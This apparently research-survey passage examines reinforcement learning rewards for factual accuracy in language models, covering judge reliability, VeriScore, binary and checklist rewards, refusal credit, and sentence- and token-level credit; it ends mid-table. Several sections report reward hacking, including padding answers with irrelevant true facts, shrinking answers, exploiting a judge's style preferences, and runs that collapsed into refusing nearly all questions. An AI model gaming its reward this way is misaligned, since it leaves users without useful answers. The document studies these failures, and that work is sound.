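A judge can agree with each of two people more often than they agree with each other, so human agreement is not an upper limit on a judge's agreement with people. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore data and agreed on 73.0% of them. The judge, gpt-5-nano, agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%.

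If each student is right 84% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, two students would agree on 73% of the claims (0.84² + 0.16²). Even a perfect judge would match each student on only 84%. A judge that matches each of them on 77% is right about 90% of the time, if its mistakes are also independent of theirs. Assuming independence favours the judge, because a misleading source or a badly worded claim can lead both the student and the judge to the same wrong answer, which counts as agreement.

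Clearer guidelines can increase agreement among experts, which raises the limit on how well a judge can agree with them. When Wilde and colleagues revised their guidelines for classifying cited sources, the experts' alpha on the same set rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Adjudication and consensus labels give the judge a single standard to match, but a claim on which two experts disagreed may still have no clearly correct label. If a policy is trained on such claims, its reward depends on which interpretation the judge applies.

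### When the judge is right and the label is wrong

A senior fact-checker at NewsBench reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was either right or had found a meaningful ambiguity. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. This is good evidence that many of the judge's apparent errors are defensible. But the 60% combines correct catches with ambiguous cases, and the instructions told experts to mark ambiguous claims true. The review also left out claims that the judge accepted and the experts rejected, where the judge may have missed errors.

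Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 public fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models checked each statement against its document, and at least one disagreed with the human label on 40% of the examples. Three more model-based checks kept only the disagreements in which the reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful, which left 344. Two people then examined each of these, taking about four minutes per example.

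The benchmark label was wrong in 117 of the 344 cases, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68. These proportions don't apply to disagreements in general, because the checks had already removed those with poor reasoning. The reviewers also found the task hard. They agreed on only 52.4% of the examples in the first round and went back over many of the rest.

Correcting the wrong labels and dropping the ambiguous examples changed the models' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers, although its macro F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Before the correction, a developer choosing a training judge had reason to prefer MiniCheck to o1 on accuracy as well as cost. The cleaning may somewhat favour general-purpose language models, because nobody inspected the examples where all four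 models agreed with a wrong label, though Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking.

Human labels are least trustworthy when one label covers a whole text. Summarisation benchmarks usually define a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested whether annotators apply that rule. They had the five open models judge each sentence, then combined the verdicts either by taking the lowest, so that one unsupported sentence fails the summary, or by taking the average. They measured how closely each result tracked the human label.

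On two of the four benchmarks, the average verdict correlated better with the human labels than the lowest verdict did for all five judges. With Qwen3-32B on HaluEval, for example, the correlation was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest. On the other two benchmarks, the average correlated better for three of the five judges. Judge errors alone could produce this pattern, because one mistaken rejection is enough to change the lowest verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how high the judges' error rates could be before the comparison became invalid, and all five judges were below that limit.

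Some summaries that people had labelled faithful contained sentences that all five judges flagged as unfaithful. Manual review confirmed that 61 of these 78 sentences were unfaithful. Annotators seem to often accept a summary that is mostly right. A judge tuned to match such labels would learn the same tolerance, and a stricter judge that found real errors would agree with the labels less often.

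Human labels can also be too strict. In the sample that Seo and colleagues took from AggreFact-CNN, a benchmark of news summaries, correction raised the number of statements labelled supported from 47 to 62 and lowered the number labelled unsupported from 47 to 21. Developers therefore can't fix human labels by making them all stricter or all more lenient.

### How unequal errors change an answer's score

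An agreement figure also averages over types of verdict that may differ greatly in reliability. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, used gpt-4.1-nano to check encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. A human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 each of "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient" evidence. The annotator's own totals were 37, 24 and 38, so the annotator disagreed with at least 9 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts. Saeed and Razniewski point out that the disagreements largely cancel out in the totals, but as with FActScore's average error, that doesn't make a single answer's score reliable.

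The most detailed audit of this kind is in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026), which retrained five models with published factuality methods and found little improvement. Two of its authors independently labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. They saw up to ten search results per claim, but not VeriScore's verdicts. If the evidence didn't settle a claim, they chose "cannot tell", which the analysis counted as unsupported, as VeriScore does.

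The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled (kappa 0.50). VeriScore's labels matched one annotator's on 80% of claims and the other's on 75%. On the 203 claims where the annotators agreed, VeriScore matched their label 84% of the time (kappa 0.65). Agreement is higher on these claims partly because they exclude the ones that people found difficult.

On those 203 claims, the annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The audit found a similar imbalance in a language model that filters out irrelevant claims. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the model's decisions to keep a claim and 55% of its decisions to remove one.

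Take an answer with 20 claims, of which VeriScore labels 15 supported and 5 unsupported. Its measured precision is 0.75. Applying the audit's rates gives a different result:

| VeriScore's label | Claims | Share truly supported | Expected supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 15 | 97% | 14.55 |
| Unsupported | 5 | 35% | 1.75 |
| Total | 20 | | 16.30 |

The expected precision is 16.3/20, or about 0.82. The gap between measured and expected precision is wider for answers with low scores. If VeriScore had accepted only 5 of the 20 claims, the measured precision would be 0.25 and the expected precision about 0.51.

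These figures illustrate the effect but do not estimate its size in real answers. Amatya and colleagues balanced their sample across VeriScore's two labels and across relevant and irrelevant claims, so irrelevant claims make up a larger share of the sample than they would of ordinary answers. The rates also exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.

If the error rates were the same for every answer, expected precision would be 0.35 + 0.62 × measured precision. GRPO scales rewards within each group, so this correction would leave the advantages unchanged. In practice, the number of wrong verdicts varies from answer to answer. Suppose VeriScore accepts 16 claims in another 20-claim answer, one more than in the answer above. If each verdict is wrong independently at the audit's rates, the answer with 15 accepted claims contains more supported claims about a quarter of the time, yet it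 receives the lower reward. Such random errors add noise and slow learning, but errors that follow a pattern, such as rejecting poorly documented facts, change what the policy learns to write.

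## Rewarding whole answers for their supported claims

The simplest way to train on claim verdicts is to reward each answer with its factual precision. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with FActScore and GRPO in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, starting from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. On LongWiki, a benchmark of questions that call for long answers, precision rose from 0.53 to 0.65 and recall fell from 0.50 to 0.47. On LongFact, a similar benchmark, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in only 30% of comparisons.

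A policy rewarded for precision can raise its score by saying less or by saying true things that don't answer the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report getting irrelevant answers in early experiments at Meta. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and a high detail level (many supported claims). A model that recited the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question would score just as well on both measures.

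### Meta's reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to close both loopholes with a reward in three parts:

*R* = *S*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*J*

As before, *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the number of all claims in the answer. *J* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ determine how much detail and relevance count. Because of the logarithm, each further supported claim adds less than the one before. An answer that doesn't separate its reasoning from the final answer in the required format receives a reward of −1 instead.

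Take a short answer with 30 of 40 claims supported and a long one with 60 of 85 supported. Leaving relevance aside, their rewards are:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 30 of 40 | 60 of 85 |
| Precision | 0.750 | 0.706 |
| Reward at λ = 0 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Reward at λ = 0.01 | 0.766 | 0.739 |
| Reward at λ = 0.1 | 1.075 | 1.109 |

At λ = 0.1, the long answer gets the higher reward, even though it contains 25 unsupported claims and the short one only 10. The short answer gets the higher reward when λ is below about 0.05.

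The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that it also favours longer answers, because *S*/(*T* + 1) equals precision multiplied by *T*/(*T* + 1), which grows with *T*. A single supported claim scores 0.5, ten out of ten score 0.91, and 40 out of 40 score 0.98, whereas plain precision would give all three answers a 1. Adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being judged supported exceeds *S*/(*T* + 1). That threshold is 50% for the one-claim answer and 73% for an answer with 30 of 40 claims supported, where plain precision would require 75%. The extra 1 therefore discourages one-sentence answers but has little effect once an answer contains dozens of claims. The detail term has more effect on such long answers, and at λ = 0.1 it lowers the threshold for the 40-claim answer with 30 supported to about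 65%.

For the relevance term, the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was about to train, as the judge. The judge first writes its own answer and then decides which of the two is better. It is instructed not to focus on factual accuracy or let length influence the verdict. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds about as much reward as turning four unsupported claims in a 40-claim answer into supported ones. A policy that gains more than that by drifting off topic still gets a higher total reward.

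The other obstacle was that the original VeriScore takes about two minutes to check an answer, mostly because it works through the steps one at a time. Meta's version takes less than five seconds on average because it sends all the sentences to the extractor in one batch, runs the web searches simultaneously and verifies the claims in parallel. It still needs a lot of computing power. Eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did the extraction and verification on 32 H100 GPUs, as many as the team used to update the policy.

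Before reinforcement learning, the team had the model write ten answers, with reasoning, to each of about 3,000 prompts, and fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. The team then ran GRPO on about 4,000 other prompts, with four answers per prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### What each part of the reward changed

The team trained the model with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

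| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

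Training on the precision term alone more than halved the unsupported claims without shrinking the answers to a few safe sentences, partly because the extra 1 in the denominator lowers the reward for very short answers. Fine-tuning on the answers with the highest plain precision, which lacks the extra 1, had cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, and reinforcement learning then raised it again. But the extra 1 has too little effect at this length to explain all of the growth. A more important reason is probably that precision was only 56% after fine-tuning, so the policy could raise its expected reward by adding any claim with a better chance than that of passing, and general statements nearly always pass.

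The rest of the table fits this explanation. Adding a small reward for detail raised both precision and detail, which might be expected to compete. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell to 36.9%, the lowest of the models in the table so far, even though this model scored highest on both factuality measures.

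Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision only 1.6 points lower than in the precision-only version. Meta reports this model, whose reward gives no weight to detail, as its main result. A model trained with all three terms and λ at 0.1 made 88% more supported claims than the original model, but GPT-4o again preferred the original's answers more often than not.

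The team also trained the fine-tuned model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of paired answers instead of scoring new ones during training. DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The team chose the DPO pairs for their difference in precision, without using the relevance judge, so this result doesn't show that online training is better at keeping answers relevant.

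The evaluation used different models from the training, for both VeriScore and the relevance comparison, so the policy did not merely learn the errors of particular models. But both stages follow VeriScore's procedure, so any kind of claim that the procedure wrongly credits would count in both. Repetition may be one example, since Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore counts near-duplicate claims separately. A sample answer that Meta published about Bellevue Hospital in New York gives both the hospital's address and its founding in 1736 twice. Nobody checked the answers by hand, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues list as a limitation.

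### Rewarding only answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced partial credit with a binary reward. Their judge, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against retrieved passages for contradictions. The answer earns 1 if the judge finds none and 0 otherwise. This takes one model call instead of one for each claim. The team also collected web pages for every prompt before training, so training required no searches. They measured two to four times the throughput of a VeriScore reward.

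Padding an answer with true but irrelevant claims doesn't raise this reward. But the incentive to say less becomes stronger, because each added claim can only lower the chance of a full score, and a reply of "I don't know" always gets one. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors, and one with 40 claims has only a 13% chance.

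The KL penalty has to counteract this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001 in one test, the policy earned its reward with brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the coefficient prevented this.

The judge also checks for contradictions instead of support. In the earlier biography of Ada Brenner, the claim that she held a teaching post in Zurich would pass even though the encyclopedia entry doesn't mention it. This avoids penalising true claims that the sources omit, but an invented post at another school would pass too.

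The results for Qwen3-8B, with factuality averaged over two long-form benchmarks, were:

| Reward | Incorrect claims (%) | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore precision | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5 | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors slightly more than VeriScore did and almost preserved the score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to everyday requests. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the policy dropped mainly false claims.

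The comparison with VeriScore overstates the binary reward's advantage. The VeriScore reward in this experiment seems to have had no relevance term, so it corresponds to Meta's precision-only version, which also did worse with GPT-4o. The team also stopped training whenever a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any benchmark of general ability, which partly explains why those scores were preserved.

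Tests of other rewards suggest that making the reward binary is not enough by itself. Training with VeriScore as a binary reward, with a cutoff at 0.5, still made the answers worse on AlpacaEval. A reward for the share of claims that nothing contradicted led the policy to write correct but less relevant statements. When the judge rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the judge's preference for certain styles. Only a binary verdict on the whole answer avoided these problems.

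Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar all-or-nothing reward without a KL penalty. An answer scores 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, and loses up to 0.2 if it contains little information. A bare answer that is certain to be supported therefore scores 0.8. A detailed answer scores 1 if every claim is supported, so adding detail raises the expected reward only if the chance of full support is above 80%.

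The penalty did not stop the answers from shrinking. After training, Qwen3-4B made 8.0 claims per biography instead of 16.6, but the share of correct claims rose from 29% to 76%. The number of correct claims per biography therefore rose from about 4.8 to 6.1, a clear improvement. The result was worse on LongFact, where about 90% of the model's claims were already correct. Training raised this to 97% but cut the number of claims from 22.6 to 14.7, so the average answer lost about six correct claims along with two wrong ones.

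### Rewarding what the model already knows

Li and colleagues at Baidu counteract this shrinkage by rewarding recall, measured against a list of facts that the model already knows. Their method, KLCF (Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework), samples eight answers per question from the original model and checks their claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become the checklist for that question. KLCF also trains a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true.

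During reinforcement learning, KLCF needs no searches. A judge compares each answer with the checklist and counts the items that the answer states correctly, contradicts or leaves out. The main part of the reward is a weighted sum of three scores:

- recall, the share of all checklist items that the answer states correctly
- checklist precision, the share stated correctly among the items that the answer either states correctly or contradicts
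- truthfulness, the small model's average score for all claims in the answer

Smaller terms reward general quality and correct formatting, and penalise excessive length. After about 20 hours of preparation, computing the factual part takes about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 11 for a parallel version of VeriScore.

An experiment with different weights on Qwen2.5-14B shows that the two loopholes work in opposite directions. Precision and recall are measured on LongWiki, and the win rate against the original model on LongFact.

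| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8 |
| Checklist and truthfulness, equally weighted | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6 |

With the truthfulness score alone, the policy became much more precise but left out nearly half of what it used to cover. The checklist alone kept recall high but lowered precision. Combining the two improved both precision and recall. The win rates of about 95% were easier to achieve because the original model had not been trained to follow instructions. But the method also worked on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, raising recall on LongFact from 0.41 to 0.69 and precision from 0.79 to 0.81.

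A simpler reward came fairly close to KLCF. Li and colleagues trained the reasoning model mentioned at the start of this section with FActScore plus a reward for the number of claims. The model's F1@*K* on LongFact was 0.685, compared with 0.692 for KLCF, and it did marginally better than KLCF on a third benchmark. However, KLCF had a higher win rate on LongFact, 79% to 70%.

The checklist gives no recall credit for a true and relevant fact that is missing from all eight of the original model's samples. Li and colleagues accept this limitation because they want training to elicit knowledge the model already has, and they don't expect it to teach new facts.

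### Credit for declining to answer

When a policy doesn't know the answer to a short question, the best response is usually to say so. If a refusal earned no more than a wrong answer, guessing would always be at least as good, so several methods give refusals some credit. Suppose a correct answer earns *c*, a wrong one *w* and a refusal *a*. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing if the chance of being right exceeds

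(*a* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

This threshold varies enormously between methods. KnowRL, in the table below, is a published method that Amatya and colleagues retrained.

| Method | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

Even a small credit can change a policy's behaviour considerably. Training with Wang and colleagues' reward cut a 7-billion-parameter Xiaomi model's wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, from 51% to 14%. The model answered only about 2% correctly before and after training, well under the 10% threshold, so refusing was usually the better choice. On the easier questions of TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 62% to 28% and correct ones rose from 37% to 46%. Wrong answers fell mostly in the first 40 training steps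 and correct ones rose mostly later, so a policy evidently learns to refuse much faster than it learns to answer correctly.

Under the binary reward, refusing always scores at least as well as answering, and only the KL penalty encourages the policy to answer. In experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues, this setup worked surprisingly well. After training, Qwen3-8B refused 55% of the questions in PopQA, which asks about facts of varying popularity. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt told the model to guess anyway, it did as well as before training, so it had not lost the ability to answer.

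In four KnowRL training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the policy ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the questions. Those runs either omitted KnowRL's initial supervised training or used the learning rate in its released code, which is ten times the rate given in its paper. In a run with the supervised training and the lower rate, refusals stayed at about 0.2%. The supervised training had made refusals rare, which probably left GRPO few to reinforce.

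The usual accuracy figure leaves out refusals, so it can rise even when a model answers fewer questions correctly. The KnowRL paper reports that its released model raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 1.9% to 4.6%, and Amatya and colleagues measured a similar rise, from 2.0% to 5.7%. But on their 500 questions, the share of refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

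### A reproduction on a common benchmark

Each of these teams chose its own models, prompts and measures, which makes their gains hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods and tested the resulting models in the same way. The methods were Meta's method; KnowRL; FLAME, which applies DPO to answers ranked by precision; FactAlign, which adds a loss for individual sentences; and FAITH, which rewards the model according to an estimate of whether it knows the answer. They used two sets of short questions and two of long-form prompts. The table gives the results for 490 biographies, with precision and F1@20 also measured after a language model removed irrelevant claims.

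| Method | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| Meta's method | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

Across all four test sets, only two results were significantly better than the original model's, and both are in this table. One is FAITH's precision on relevant claims, which means little because FAITH's replies were about three words long. It had learned to reply this briefly before reinforcement learning, during supervised training on the short reference answers to quiz questions. The other is the F1@20 of Meta's method on relevant claims, which is 0.017 above the original model's. This gain was no longer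 significant when Amatya and colleagues raised *K* from 20 to 23, the typical number of claims once they added the retrained model to their comparison.

For every model that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of everyday factual requests. These drops are upper limits, because the human audit found that the filter often removes relevant claims too.

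With Meta's method, 36% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, but the figure is weak evidence for that because it is at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for all the methods that wrote long answers. Individual answers are better evidence. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on Meta's precision term. The earlier answer with 30 of 40 claims supported would score 0.83 even with the full bonus for relevance, so the reward ranks the useless answer higher. The model had trained without the relevance term, but including it in a second run made no measurable difference to the results.

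These results are weak evidence about Meta's method at full scale. The reproduction ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and updated only a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter) instead of the whole model. The average reward rose by only 0.014 during training, so the policy had hardly begun to optimise it. A run this short could neither confirm nor refute the rise in precision on biographies that Meta reported, from 26% to 47%. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and also used adapters for the other four.

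The methods' results also varied in their original setups. FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from, although a version retrained without part of the training data got worse. FLAME's gain in factuality also held up, but its claim to preserve helpfulness did not. Its win rate against conventional training was 38%, compared with 51% in the original paper, though Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes for the reward models that FLAME's developers never released.

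In another independent test, *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with the VeriScore reward and with the binary reward, as baselines for their own method. The table shows the average F1@*K* over five long-form benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
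| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B, the model Meta trained, improved by more than 6 points with either reward, which suggests that the reproduction's null result is partly due to its short training. The two smaller Qwen models did not improve. For Qwen3-8B, this is hard to reconcile with the findings of Chen, Asai and colleagues, since dropping half the claims in a biography while keeping nearly all the correct ones should also raise F1@*K*. Researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, and the training prompts also differed. Models trained to abstain had much lower F1@*K* scores, between 24 and 44, because an answer without supported claims gets zero.

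The size of the measured effect also depends on the judge used for the final test. Amatya and colleagues regraded the short answers with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o, which changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The second judge was more lenient. It raised the original model's measured accuracy from 42% to 47%, and that of the model trained with Meta's method from 23% to 29%, so the large gap between them remained. Almost all of that gap had appeared in the supervised stage, before any reward from VeriScore.

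The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of judge. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. The model trained with Meta's method was slightly less precise than the original model when checked against web search results, but significantly more precise when checked against Wikipedia.

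## Rewarding single sentences and tokens

With one score per answer, GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage. A longer biography of Ada Brenner shows the problem:

> Ada Brenner was a Swiss engineer. She was born in Basel in 1901. She designed the Varen Bridge. The bridge opened in 1938. She later taught in Zurich.

Only the second sentence is false, because Brenner was born in 1904, not 1901. Suppose the answer's score is its share of true sentences, 0.8, and the other three answers in its group score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so every token in the answer gets an advantage of +1.41, including the incorrect "1901".

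Suppose each true sentence earns 1 and each false one −1. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) converts such rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean from each sentence's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the answers' average rewards. If all sentences are equally long, the four answers average 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, so the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.28.

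| Sentences | Advantage, whole-answer reward | Advantage, sentence reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 and 5 (true) | +1.41 | +2.83 |
| 2 (false) | +1.41 | −4.24 |

The five sentence advantages still average +1.41. The sentence reward moves credit around within the answer and leaves the total unchanged.

A policy can also learn the right year from a whole-answer reward, because over many groups, answers with "1904" score slightly higher than similar answers with "1901". But variation in the rest of the answer affects the score far more than one claim does, so the policy needs many answers to learn the difference. The main hoped-for benefit of finer rewards is that the policy can learn the same thing from fewer answers.

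### From a verdict to a token

Once a judge has checked a claim, its verdict reaches the policy in three steps:

1. A formula turns the verdict into a number.
2. A program finds the words that the claim came from.
3. The tokens of those words receive the number, usually combined with a reward for the whole answer, and the ordinary update follows.

Finding the words a claim came from is difficult because extractors reword the text. The words "Ada Brenner was born in 1901" don't appear in the biography. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLFH, which looks for the longest sequence of text that the claim and the sentence share in the same order, allowing gaps. It puts the claim's reward on the last matching token, here "1901", and the training algorithm passes part of that reward back to earlier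 tokens.

FARCA, a method published in August 2026, has GPT-4o return each claim along with the words it came from. Rules then correct common mistakes with repeated names, pronouns and lists. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the program matched 98.3% of claims to tokens, but that figure counts every match, whether or not the program found the right words.

Rewarding individual claims matters when a sentence is partly true. The second sentence of the biography contains a true claim about Basel and a false one about 1901, and a sentence-level reward makes both less likely. FARCA can make "Basel" more likely and "1901" less likely. The words "She was born in" belong to both claims, so they get the average of the two claims' rewards.

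Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, avoid matching claims to tokens by training on sentences. They extend Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from answers labelled acceptable or unacceptable and doesn't need pairs. FactAlign applies the same loss to each sentence, treating it as a continuation of the prompt and the sentences before it:

total loss = answer loss + 2 × sentence loss

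The answer loss makes an answer more likely if its F1@100 is above 0.75 and less likely otherwise. The sentence loss makes a sentence more likely if all its claims pass a fact check and less likely otherwise. GPT-3.5 Turbo extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The policy writes new answers for each of three training rounds, so the labelled answers stay similar to those it currently produces. Huang and Chen report better factual accuracy and helpfulness, and Amatya and colleagues measured a gain of 2.7 points in F1@100 for the released Llama model. Neither result shows how much the sentence loss contributed, because the comparison also includes the effects of the answer loss and general preference data.

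Rewards for single sentences or tokens cannot penalise an omitted fact, because there is no text to attach the penalty to. This is one reason to keep some reward for the whole answer.

### Where the verdicts come from

In RLFH the policy judges itself. It extracts the claims from its own answer and compares each with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It also rates each claim's importance from 1 to 5. The reward for a claim's truth is

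*r* = *f*(verdict) × |*g*(importance)|,

where *f* and *g* are hand-set tables of values. For Qwen2.5-7B, *f* is 0.45 for a correct claim, −1.0 for one that the evidence doesn't settle and −1.7 for a wrong one. A separate reward for each sentence grows with the importance of its claims.

Wen and colleagues trained on questions from HotpotQA and tested on HotpotQA, another question dataset and biographies. Average factual precision rose by 0.030 to 0.668 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.047 to 0.686 for Llama-3.1-8B. The best of four earlier methods brought the Llama model to 0.653. Wen and colleagues warn that a policy that grades itself could learn to approve its own errors, but the final scores, which came from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, still improved. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge gave the same result for Qwen and a slightly lower one, 0.675, for Llama.

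Fan and colleagues' method, CorVer, scores each sentence without a judge model, using how often the sentence's subject and object occur near each other in Wikipedia. A model with half a billion parameters extracts the pair, and an index returns the count. They argue that a policy and a judge trained on similar text may lack the same knowledge. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, accepted a wrong ZIP code for the town of Ronkonkoma.

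| Occurrences together | Sentence reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

The policy also gets a reward of 2 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one or a refusal, and another reward for correct formatting. An answer's correctness therefore usually outweighs its sentence rewards.

The counts are a crude guide to truth. Several of the paper's authors checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were true, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. CorVer therefore penalises some true sentences with low counts and rewards some false ones with high counts. It also ignores the relation between subject and object, so "the Flyers lost the Stanley Cup" would score the same as "the Flyers won the Stanley Cup".

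Even so, it worked on short factual questions. On four models, Fan and colleagues measured average accuracy 1.1 to 4.3 points higher than with FSPO, the strongest competing method, which checks each sentence with a small verifier model. Training the two Qwen3 models in that comparison took just under two hours on average, compared with ten for FSPO. The reasoning itself improved less, with the share of supported claims rising from 83.7% to 85.0% in a separate test of Llama-3.2-3B.

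A third source of verdicts is the model's own internal activations. In *Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers called probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labelled claims as supported or invented, and the probes learned to predict those labels from the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B.

Their method, RLFR, gives each suspicious claim a short task of its own. When a probe flags a claim in a long answer, the policy sees it in a separate context and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it. The reward for that response is

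reward = legibility × relevance × probe score.

The base model rates the first two factors. A second probe scores retractions and a third scores corrections. Each response concerns one claim, so the credit problem hardly arises.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of this reduction depends on running the probes after training as well:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
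|---|---|
| The policy invents less in its first draft | 10 |
| Seeing its own corrections makes it more careful in the rest of the answer | 35 |
| The corrections remove errors directly | 13 |

The 58% also required sampling 32 responses to each flagged claim and choosing among them with the reward probes. With the same monitoring and the ability to insert its own corrections, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 30%. The 10 points are the best measure of what the reward taught the policy about writing. They didn't come from saying less, since the policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training.

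Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing rewards with the probes for 300 training steps at about $3,800, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. The probes were less reliable in use than in validation. The probe that flags inventions had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data, but in the full system the monitoring caught only 56% of hallucinations, and 15% of the claims it flagged were not hallucinations. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so any errors it makes consistently would not show up in the results.

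### Whether finer credit helps

Three of the papers compared rewarding individual sentences or claims with giving one score to the whole response. They kept the verdicts the same and changed only where the reward went. This is a more direct comparison than measuring improvement over an untrained model, which doesn't show that one method is better than the other.

| Method, model and measure | Before training | Whole answer | Sentence | Claim |
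|---|---|---|---|---|
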